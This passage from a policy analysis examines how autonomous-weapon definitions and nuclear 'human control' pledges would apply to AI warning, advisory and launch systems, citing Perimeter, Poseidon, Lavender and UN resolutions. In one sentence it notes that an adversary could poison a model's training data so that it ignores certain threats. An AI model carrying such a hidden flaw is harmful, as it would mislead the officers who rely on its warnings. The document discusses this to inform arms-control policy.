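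In his draft of 31 August 2026, the Chair added the words "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion, which could change the result. If the adopted text kept them, the exclusion would no longer cover C, because no person determines when it fires. That alone would not make C an autonomous weapon, because it would still have to identify and select targets as well as engage them. However, the Chair asked delegates to read the parts of paragraph 25 as a single package, and an exclusion that depended on timing would suggest that people have not fully selected a target until they have also decided when to attack it.

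On the most natural reading of the texts, a version of C with a fixed target list is outside paragraph 25 and is semi-autonomous under the directive, although the directive leaves more room for argument. A version that picks among lists or searches for targets is an autonomous weapon under both. This is odd, because a drone that chooses between two tanks would get closer scrutiny than a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, provided a person had entered the machine's targets in advance.

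States could remove the oddity by treating any automatic timing as target selection, but this would classify many ordinary fire-control computers as autonomous weapons. They would do better to expand the definition of an autonomous weapon to include systems that determine whether an attack takes place. The 2023 bill came close by requiring human control over the time of use, but it put this requirement in the definition of human control, where it could not widen the definition of an autonomous weapon.

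### A system spread over many sites

Even if C's triggering function is enough, opponents can object that a nuclear command network is not one system. Geneva delegates arguing over "functionally integrated" noted that a weapon may depend on much equipment that is not part of it. Su and colleagues report that the US definition of nuclear command and control covers infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, and the direction and management of forces. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications. It would be strange to call the whole US network a weapon, since much of it exists to help people communicate.

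The functional argument can be made without including the whole network. One can start at the missile and work backwards, including each component whose output leads to a launch with no human act in between, and stop at the first point where a person must act. In a force where crews turn keys, the chain stops at the crew. In C, it runs back through the communication links to the software that checks the launch conditions. Those parts "operate together", in the words of the later Geneva draft, because engineers must have connected them for C to work.

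The armed forces have treated widely separated equipment as one system since the 1950s. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, the "semi-automated ground environment" that directed US continental air defence. Radars around the edge of the country fed computers, which generated tracks of reported targets and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators ordered those defences to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates to the "shooters" without a person in between. In this account SAGE was not an autonomous weapon, because people gave the order to attack, but it was designed and run as a single system despite the distance between its parts.

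Directive 3000.09 also allows an autonomous weapon to be away from the site it protects, since one of the directive's exemptions from senior review covers networked defences arranged this way. The exemption does not show that a weapon's own parts may be thousands of kilometres apart, but the directive has no rule that they must be close together.

Shared sensors are harder to classify. An early-warning satellite might send data both to C and to officers who have nothing to do with C. One could treat it as part of the weapon or as an outside source of information, like the navigation satellites that many missiles use. The choice would affect which equipment needs testing and legal review, but not whether C is an autonomous weapon, because the software, links and missiles would form one without the satellite.

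### Perimeter

The closest real counterpart to C is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Blair, the former US launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on combat duty.

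Most of what outsiders know about how Perimeter works comes from former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who had worked on it. In their account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would check for the light, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

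If this account is right, Perimeter is not a version of C, because it gives the crew the authority to launch but does not launch anything itself. The crew's act is an "intervention by a human", so Perimeter falls outside the Geneva description, even if standing orders left the crew little to decide. Yarynich and others saw the crew as a safeguard because its members could refuse.

Some former Soviet officials have described a fully automatic version of the system, with no crew, while others have said that the leadership considered one and rejected it. Russia has not published the system's design, which may have changed a good deal since the 1980s.

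A fully automatic Perimeter would closely match C and raise the same problem of pre-planned targets. If its command rockets only sent launch orders to missiles whose targets planners had already loaded, the system would determine when to launch but would not select any targets. It might then fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even with no crew.

### Poseidon

A counterpart to D is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said it had run on its reactor in a test. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review called it an "undersea autonomous torpedo", but "autonomous" may mean only that it has no crew and steers itself.

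If Poseidon's operators send it to a particular port, they have selected the target and the torpedo only has to find its way there. Under Directive 3000.09 it would be semi-autonomous, like other "fire and forget" weapons, and paragraph 25 would exclude it. Türkiye took a similar view in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the Geneva text does not rule out autonomous navigation within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. That is one state's reading, but no delegation disputed it at that meeting.

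Poseidon would be harder to classify if its target were moving. Putin's 2018 announcement mentioned aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal targets. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so operators might be unable to update a deep-running torpedo on the ships' position. If they had picked a particular carrier group and Poseidon only had to track it, the directive would still treat the ships as a specific target group. If they sent it to attack any carrier group in a stretch of ocean, Poseidon would choose the target and would meet both texts' definitions of an autonomous weapon, although the Geneva text is limited to conventional weapons. A president's order to launch it would not change this, because both definitions concern what the weapon does after a person activates it.

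The same torpedo might be able either to travel to a fixed port or to search for its own target. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement on autonomous weapons, discusses a missile that can recognise tanks. The United States considers it semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, and autonomous when he sends it to loiter and find tanks. US practice therefore classifies a weapon by how it is used, although one that its makers intend for both uses still needs the senior review. The Geneva Chair's test depends on what a system can do, so a torpedo that could search for its own target might count as an autonomous weapon even when it is sent to a fixed port. Russia has published nothing about how Poseidon finds or confirms a target, and the torpedo's status under either test depends on software that outsiders have not seen.

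## The view that machine advice should be covered too

The Geneva text and the Pentagon's directive both exclude a program from the rules on autonomous weapons if a person takes even one action between its output and an attack. Campaigners and some scholars think this test is too easy to pass. In their view, the rules exist to ensure that people choose whom or what to attack. If a machine finds the target or picks the response and a person only approves it, they argue, the machine has made that choice, even though a human sent the order.

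The argument for covering machine advice is that an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is not really making the decision. It does not apply to officers who check recommendations against other evidence and sometimes reject them, so supporters have to show that approval often becomes automatic. Most of the cases they cite come from conventional rather than nuclear war.

### Who wants advice covered

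Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) make the most direct proposal in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They want extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, it depends on machine learning or similar methods that bring risks such as misidentified targets or unpredictable escalation. Second, at least one of its AI functions contributes to "decision making or advising on the use of lethal force" with some autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it. They call these systems AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons, so a program that only advises could count as a weapon.

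B, which ranks options for a leader, would meet both criteria if it used machine learning. A probably would too, because its classification of a warning contributes to the decision to retaliate. But C, which launches missiles by itself, would fall outside the category if it ran on ordinary code, because it would fail the AI criterion.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions "regardless of human oversight", and either banning or tightly constraining AI advice on nuclear strategy. They point out that in its 2022 National Defense Strategy, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for any launch but did not mention AI advisers.

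Campaigners have raised decision-support software in Geneva since at least August 2024, when Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of more than 300 groups, told the expert group it was "horrified" by reports of Israel's use of such software in Gaza. A year later, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to "maintain a broad characterisation" of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch worried in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the word "identify" could narrow the scope.

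Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, makes the fullest set of demands. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that systems do not work faster, or on a larger scale, than their users can follow. The moratorium would probably cover B, because its options include targets. Whether it would cover A is less clear, because A assesses whether an attack is under way and does not propose targets.

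Human Rights Watch, however, treats machine advice and autonomous weapons as separate subjects. It does not call advice a weapon, and it wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters of covering machine advice therefore disagree about whether to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon or write different rules for advice.

No government appears to have formally proposed adding decision support to the Geneva text. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, SIPRI, 2025) reports that some policymakers want a multilateral response to decision support, which is a much looser demand.

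### From information to veto

Decision-support software can describe a situation (for example, by filtering and flagging information), predict what an enemy will do, or recommend a target or course of action. Blanchard and Bruun stress that one system may do any or all of these. The table orders these functions by how much they leave to the person, and adds the case in which the machine acts without approval.

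| What the software does | What the person still does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Shows raw information | Finds and interprets what matters | A screen of radar tracks and infrared detections |
| Filters or labels it | Judges the label and whatever the filter left in | A, which labels a warning as an attack, a test or a false alarm |
| Ranks alternatives | Compares them and chooses | B, which ranks response options |
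| Recommends one action | Accepts or rejects it | A version of B that shows only its top option |
| Acts unless someone vetoes it | Notices a mistake and stops the action in time | A version of B that sends its top option to the missiles after five minutes |

The existing texts distinguish systems that engage targets by themselves from systems that leave that decision to an operator. The US Patriot air-defence system can work either way, depending on a setting its crew controls. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself. This example helps the case for covering machine advice, because the machine selects the target in both modes.

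Those supporters would draw the line higher in the table, but the form of the output does not determine where advice becomes selection. Someone who has the underlying data and a day to study it can still have a real choice after receiving a single recommendation, while a president who has to decide within minutes may have almost none even with a ranked list. If A only filtered signals and discarded every one it took for a false alarm, it alone would still have decided that those signals did not matter, because the officers would never see them.

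A better test is whether the person could realistically have reached a different answer. To do that, they would need to see the alternatives, have some independent evidence about them and have time to think. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

On this test, B might only advise during a slow crisis but effectively select the response during a 15-minute missile attack, with the same code. A rule on advice would have to regulate the conditions in which people use the software as well as the software itself. Such a rule would be harder to write than a ban on automatic launch, and much harder for outsiders to check.

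### Gaza and Iran

Campaigners most often cite Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that it had flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the reporting, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each name before a strike. Although they knew the system sometimes made errors, they often confirmed only that the target was male, and one officer described himself as a rubber stamp.

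If the report is accurate, Lavender would still fall outside the Geneva description, because an officer approved each target. It is the clearest example of what supporters fear, since the officers had formal authority but hardly checked the targets. Another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reached a given place.

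The Israeli military disputes this account. It has denied using AI to identify militants and says its systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The dispute is therefore mostly about how officers used the output. The 20-second figure comes from unnamed officers, and outsiders cannot check it against military records. Human Rights Watch has separately documented four Israeli digital tools that it says rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

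The other main case is the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, together with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Human Rights Watch, citing press reports, says they used the two systems to identify priority targets and help select munitions. The United States has said that it used AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions, but the evidence for Claude's role comes from press reports. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

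A civil society coalition argued in June that AI had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the war, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). The coalition said a human in the loop risked "rubber-stamping" killing at that speed. Its figure averages about 40 targets an hour but doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each one. Many teams can review targets in parallel, and planners may have prepared some long before the war.

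Peter Asaro, a robotics scholar and vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, told AFP that AI targeting seemed likely because the planning looked short and the target list long. He left open how much humans had reviewed the targets (Malay Mail, 2026). Some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths on too much reliance on AI, but Asia Times wrote early in the war that it was not publicly known whether AI had played any part in the deadliest strikes, including one on a girls' school in Minab. The Iran case is good evidence that armed forces now use such software on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence than Gaza that people stopped checking its output.

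The Iran case also shows how a rule about autonomous weapons can fail to cover machine advice. Varella (2026) recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that the US government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused to change them. If officers approved each target in Iran, the reported use would not have broken that restriction.

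Neither case closely matches a nuclear decision. Lavender's reviewers handled many similar nominations, which encourages habit, whereas a leader might see B's list in a real crisis only once. The officers who receive A's warnings are more like Lavender's reviewers, because they routinely assess missile launches, almost none of which are attacks. If A's labels were right for years, the officers might get used to trusting them.

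Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force that speeds up its own targeting cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for poor checks. In a nuclear attack, the time pressure comes from the enemy's missiles, but a state still partly chooses its deadline if it keeps silo missiles that it must fire before the enemy's warheads land.

### The ICRC's distinction

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes machine advice seriously but does not treat systems that give it as autonomous weapons. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, does not cover decision-support systems. The paper stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where, because sensors trigger the attack when something matches a general target profile.

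A leader using B knows which option he is ordering, so the ICRC's main worry about autonomous weapons does not arise in the same form. The remedies differ too. The ICRC wants to limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, and to make sure that a person can switch it off. A maximum area or duration would make little sense for a ranked list, but B's users would need time, training and access to the evidence behind the ranking.

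According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC has warned that decision-support systems may undermine the judgements that the laws of war require of people. It has also argued that states should conduct legal weapons reviews of decision-support software that influences how they use weapons. On that reasoning, a state would have to review B even though B is not an autonomous weapon.

### How much software a rule would cover

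The obvious objection is that a rule on advice could cover most command software. Armed forces use decision support for supplies, maintenance, forecasting and war games as well as for targeting. Even a rule limited to software that contributes to advice on lethal force might cover a program that sharpens satellite images or translates intercepted messages, and a nuclear command system would contain many such borderline cases.

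Supporters can reply by narrowing the rule. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues for judging particular systems rather than AI as a whole, and it discusses intelligence-processing software separately from software that nominates or recommends targets. States could regulate only the programs that propose a target or a response. This rule would cover B and exclude the image sharpener, but it would probably exclude A too. That would be a serious gap in nuclear command, because a false warning could lead a president to consider retaliation when nobody has attacked.

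Some advice also makes mistakes less likely. Software might improve estimates of civilian harm in a conventional strike, or help officers recognise a false missile alarm. A complete ban would remove these benefits, which is a good reason to prefer the tight constraints that Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer as an alternative.

The other objection is that covering decision support could set back the negotiations. SIPRI researchers warned in February 2025 that adding it could take the expert group "back to square one", because it might reopen the description of an autonomous weapon that states had taken years to work out. Some people argue that the group could still take up decision support, because its mandate refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. But the group decides by consensus, and at its March 2026 session, according to Varella, the United States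 refused to accept the term "human control" even for autonomous weapons and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Agreement on control over advice was therefore unlikely.

Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: adding decision support to the existing talks, starting a new process for it, or taking no specific approach. The existing talks offer a decade of expertise on how people work with machines, but they have mostly avoided distinguishing AI from other technology, so problems specific to AI might get too little attention there. A new process could deal with those problems but would need money, diplomats and political support.

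A separate process seems better, mainly because advice needs different safeguards from weapons. Its weakness is that systems like Patriot move between the two categories, so states would have to make sure that at least one set of rules always covered them.

### The General Assembly's talks on military AI

A process similar to that one has begun at the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It covers military AI generally, so decision support falls within it. SIPRI notes that China abstained when the First Committee voted on the text. The Secretary-General published a report on the subject in June 2025.

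The General Assembly then adopted Resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against it, as did Burundi. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and asked for a factual summary for the First Committee, as UNODA explains, but it did not start treaty negotiations.

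The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed both Maven and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most agreed only that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) saw a chance of a single permanent forum but thought the great powers' reluctance would make it difficult.

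Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, but nuclear command also came up. Some participants warned that integrating AI into nuclear command could cause escalation. NDTV reported that India's ambassador, speaking about military AI generally, said responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". According to Klare, numerous participants insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. A state that used A and B could agree with these participants without changing anything, because a leader still gives the order in both cases.

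## The view that nuclear launch needs its own rule on human control

In October 2025, six countries without nuclear weapons asked the UN General Assembly to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The UN record of the draft names them as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Their text does not use the term "autonomous weapon". It fits the view that nuclear launch needs its own rule, so that countries can limit launch software without first settling whether it is a weapon.

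The idea is older than the resolution. The Arms Control Association recounts that in January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements, but their wording differs enough to change the result for A and B.

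### Why leave the autonomous-weapon category aside

Rules on autonomous weapons mostly address attacks on the wrong people or objects. An accidental nuclear war could start because the decision to attack was itself a mistake. If an AI system labelled a harmless rocket launch as an attack and the leader retaliated, every missile might still hit the target that planners had chosen for it.

In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming US missiles. Su and colleagues cite the incident to show the danger of relying on immature systems. Oko did not select targets or fire weapons, so a rule on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it, even though its false alarm could have led to a nuclear war.

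AI adds its own problems. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out that there is little data on nuclear crises for training a model and few benchmarks for testing it. A model that does well in simulations may therefore fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model ignores certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. These are mainly problems with A and B, which the Geneva text leaves out.

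At a forum in New York in November 2026, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI processing could leave less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately. With A, officers might get fewer false alarms but have less time to question them.

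A separate rule would also avoid the odd result that C may fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if people fixed its target list in advance. A rule on human control of launch would depend on whether a person decided to fire, regardless of who wrote the list.

Supporters can add that only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas the Geneva talks need consensus among 128 parties. An agreement on launch could start with two states, as it did when Presidents Biden and Xi made their joint statement in November 2024. But the nine governments negotiating a rule would also be the ones it restricts, and a small group faces less pressure from other states.

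A commitment made under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, although the treaty's regular review conferences might make it the natural forum for such a rule. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside it, and India and Pakistan, as neighbours, have very little time to react to each other's missiles. Su and colleagues suggest using the summits on responsible military AI and the working groups of the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative, where nuclear-armed and other states can exchange views. All nine states belong to the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions do not bind them.

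States cannot completely separate the nuclear problem from the conventional one. Su and colleagues warn that states, even those without nuclear weapons, could use AI-enabled conventional weapons to attack nuclear command infrastructure. A rule on launch would not limit such weapons, although a government that feared losing its command system might launch sooner. The nuclear debate has also taken the term "human control", and the disagreement over its meaning, from the talks on autonomous weapons.

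### Three formulas for human control

Governments have used three main formulas. They all contain the verb "maintain", which allows each government to assume that it already complies.

**The decision formula** comes from the statement by Biden and Xi, who agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It applies only to that decision. It does not cover A's classification or B's ranking, which come before the decision, however much they influence it. It also does not mention sending or carrying out the order, which come afterward.

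C is the system the formula most clearly seems to rule out. But the formula does not say when the decision must be made, so C's owners could argue that a leader decided to use nuclear weapons, on certain conditions, by switching C on. This reading is strained, since the leader might have hoped and expected that the conditions would never arise. Requiring a human decision after the warning of an attack would exclude that reading.

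D complies if people choose its target and order its launch. If it picks its own target, the answer depends on whether "the decision to use" includes choosing what to destroy. A leader who orders D to attack somewhere in an enemy country has decided to use a nuclear weapon, but has left a large part of the decision to a machine.

In a joint paper submitted to the NPT Review Conference in August 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording, which dates from that paper, covers steps both before and after the decision.

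Classifying a warning is surely critical to informing a president who may have to respond within minutes, so the formula applies to A. It probably applies to B too, because the order of the options is part of what the leader learns. Both systems can stay in use if people control and take part in the steps they perform, and the officers who judge A's classifications arguably do so already. A version of A that discarded supposed false alarms without telling anyone would be harder to defend, because nobody would take part in that step.

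If B sends its ranking straight to the leader, the only person involved is the one being informed. The three governments' formula allows them to say either that this is enough or that a military adviser must examine the ranking first. Only requiring the adviser would change how people used B.

C would break this formula even if switching it on counted as a decision, because it would carry out that decision with no human involvement. A version of D that chose its own target would probably break it too, since choosing a target is critical to executing an attack. Taken literally, though, "all actions critical to" executing an order would include steering the weapon, and no one steers a ballistic missile by hand in flight. So the formula must have an unstated limit on which critical actions need a person.

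**The systems formula** appears in General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which calls for human control and oversight over "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". It covers the systems rather than the decision or the actions around it. Under the broad US definition of nuclear command, A and B would both be parts of those systems. Under China's narrower definition, which is mostly limited to software, the formula might cover A's code but not the satellites that send it data.

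This formula covers the most equipment but may require the least of the people who run it. Someone can control and oversee a computer system by approving its settings, watching its performance and being able to switch it off, without having to check any particular warning. C's owners might claim to satisfy the formula by posting an officer who could stop a launch, though few of the formula's supporters would accept that. The formula would probably not cover most of D's onboard guidance, because a vehicle that carries a warhead is not normally part of a command system, though its radio link would be.

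| System | Decision formula | Informing-and-executing formula | Systems formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, classifies warnings | Untouched | People must take part in assessing the warning | People must oversee A |
| B, ranks options | Untouched while the leader chooses | People must take part in preparing the advice, but the leader alone may be enough | People must oversee B |
| C, launches automatically | Ruled out, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Ruled out | Probably ruled out, unless an officer's power to stop it is enough |
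| D, target chosen by people | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly outside |
| D, target chosen by the vehicle | Unclear | Probably ruled out | Mostly outside |

The informing-and-executing formula is the most useful of these for A and B because it applies to the moments when they could mislead someone. It would be more useful if it defined "critical" and "involvement."

### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* on 1 December 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The preamble names the danger as "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use" and mentions shorter response times, automation bias, hacking and hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact).

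The preamble also takes note of both earlier formulas. It attributes the decision formula to China and the United States and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It attributes the informing-and-executing formula only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States also signed the 2022 paper containing it.

The Assembly "demands" in paragraph 1 that human control and oversight continue until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand covers all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it would also cover a version of C that ran on ordinary code.

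Paragraph 2 is more specific but less strongly worded. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish national policies and doctrines stating that command systems that integrate AI will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states should also tell relevant forums what they have done, though only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

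"Initiate decisions" is ambiguous. It most naturally refers to a machine that decides to use nuclear weapons and starts to act on that decision, as C would. But it can also refer to a machine that starts the process leading to a decision. If A's classification automatically summoned the president to an emergency conference, A would have initiated a decision in this looser sense, even though the president made it. A government that wanted to keep A could easily choose the first reading, since the resolution contains no definitions that would prevent this.

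The second assurance also has a gap. It covers "such systems", meaning those that integrate AI, and Mennesson and Harjani take AI in this setting to mean systems trained on large amounts of data, not programs that follow fixed rules. On that reading, a fixed-rule launch system would come under the general demand in paragraph 1 but not under the assurance written with automatic launch in mind. The fully automatic version of Perimeter that some former Soviet officials have described would be a fixed-rule system.

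It is also unclear which states paragraph 2 addresses. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for the five nuclear-armed states it recognises. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, the request does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Paragraph 1 avoids this problem because it does not specify who must maintain control.

Paragraph 3 stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in autumn 2026.

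The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these governments objected to the wording or the forum but accepted human control in principle.

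The separate votes on parts of the text show more about where the disagreement lay. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on only two paragraphs. The Assembly approved the preamble's warning about AI's technical limitations by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the decision to return to the subject in 2026 by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control. Opponents may have disliked that paragraph too, but they chose to test support for the warning and the follow-up.

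Two other resolutions in the same session won much more support than the nuclear text, which is a problem for those who want a separate nuclear rule. The Assembly adopted its text on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and resolution 80/58 on military AI in general won 167 votes. France and the United Kingdom voted against the nuclear text but not against the one on military AI. Treating nuclear command separately made the sponsors' text more precise, but it reduced support and did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

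### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Most of the governments that did not vote for the resolution have made their own pledges. The table lists their votes alongside the pledges that the Arms Control Association had collected by July 2026.

| State | Vote on 80/23 | Pledge on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Informing-and-executing formula (2022), decision formula (2024), new wording (2026) |
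| United Kingdom | Against | "Human political control" at all times, and the informing-and-executing formula (both 2022) |
| France | Against | Informing-and-executing formula (2022), noted again in 2026 |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Abstained | Decision formula (2024), weapon systems "under human control" (2025) |
| India | Abstained | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
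| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Against | None listed |
| North Korea | Against | None listed |

In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT Review Conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" those decisions. Dropping the words "all actions critical to" could make the promise broader, because it no longer covers only critical actions. It could also make the promise looser, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, whereas the old wording called for a person at each critical step. The Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation of the same policy,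 which is probably how the administration meant it.

Congress's policy, in section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, protects only "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers the part of the 2022 formula about executing decisions but not the part about informing them, so it does not apply to A or B. It weighs against C, since nobody would take a positive action between C's trigger and the launch. However, the clause depends on there being a presidential decision to execute, and C's critics would say there is none.

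Russia accepts human control in its statements but avoids defining it. In its comment on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, Russia called human control "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it did not want international agreements to contain terms such as "meaningful human control", because international law does not clearly define them. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia said that its top military and political leaders keep strict oversight of nuclear weapons. These quotations come from unofficial machine translations, so they are not a safe basis for arguments about single words. In any case, "decisive role" does not specify which actions a person must perform.

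In a white paper of November 2025, China went beyond the Biden–Xi sentence by saying that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This stated purpose is narrower than the one in resolution 80/23. It does not cover a launch that the leadership ordered because A had raised a false alarm, since that launch would be authorised.

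India's pledge is the most recent from a state outside the NPT. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made it in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. He spoke of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include raising the alert level as well as firing. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders control the weapons so closely. The pledge therefore requires India to give up little for now. ORF also argues that India should upgrade its command infrastructure and must stay flexible while other countries adopt military AI, so the pledge might become more restrictive later.

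Pakistan has expressed support for a principle that it wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse, which is not quite a promise about its own forces. But it also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series of meetings held outside the UN. The *Blueprint* repeats the informing-and-executing formula and calls this kind of human control "especially crucial". The United States, the United Kingdom and France endorsed it as well. Of the other nuclear-armed states, the Association lists only Pakistan as an endorser.

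According to these records, the number of nuclear-armed states that accept human control over launch decisions has risen from three in 2022 to seven. Fewer accept the stricter formula, which also requires human control over the steps that inform those decisions. China and India have not accepted that requirement, so both could use AI systems to inform launch decisions without breaking their commitments.

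### The 2026 meetings

The NPT Review Conference was the obvious chance to turn the separate pledges into a joint one, since the American, Russian and French reports to it all dealt with human control. But the conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, so the three statements remained national ones. A drawback of using nuclear forums is that a sentence about launch software is unlikely to be adopted if the document containing it fails for other reasons, such as the much older dispute over disarmament.

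In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved the Japanese resolution mentioned in the title of the Jiji article. The resolution refers to the failed conference and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate on disarmament. The vote was 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, so nuclear-armed states were divided even on a general appeal. Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the same session.

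The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons for the states that join it. On 4 December 2026, its 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story. The mention of early warning removed some of the doubt over whether "command systems" include AI that advises on launch decisions. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the clearest wording on such AI came from governments that would never operate it.

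### Can states make the promises precise later?

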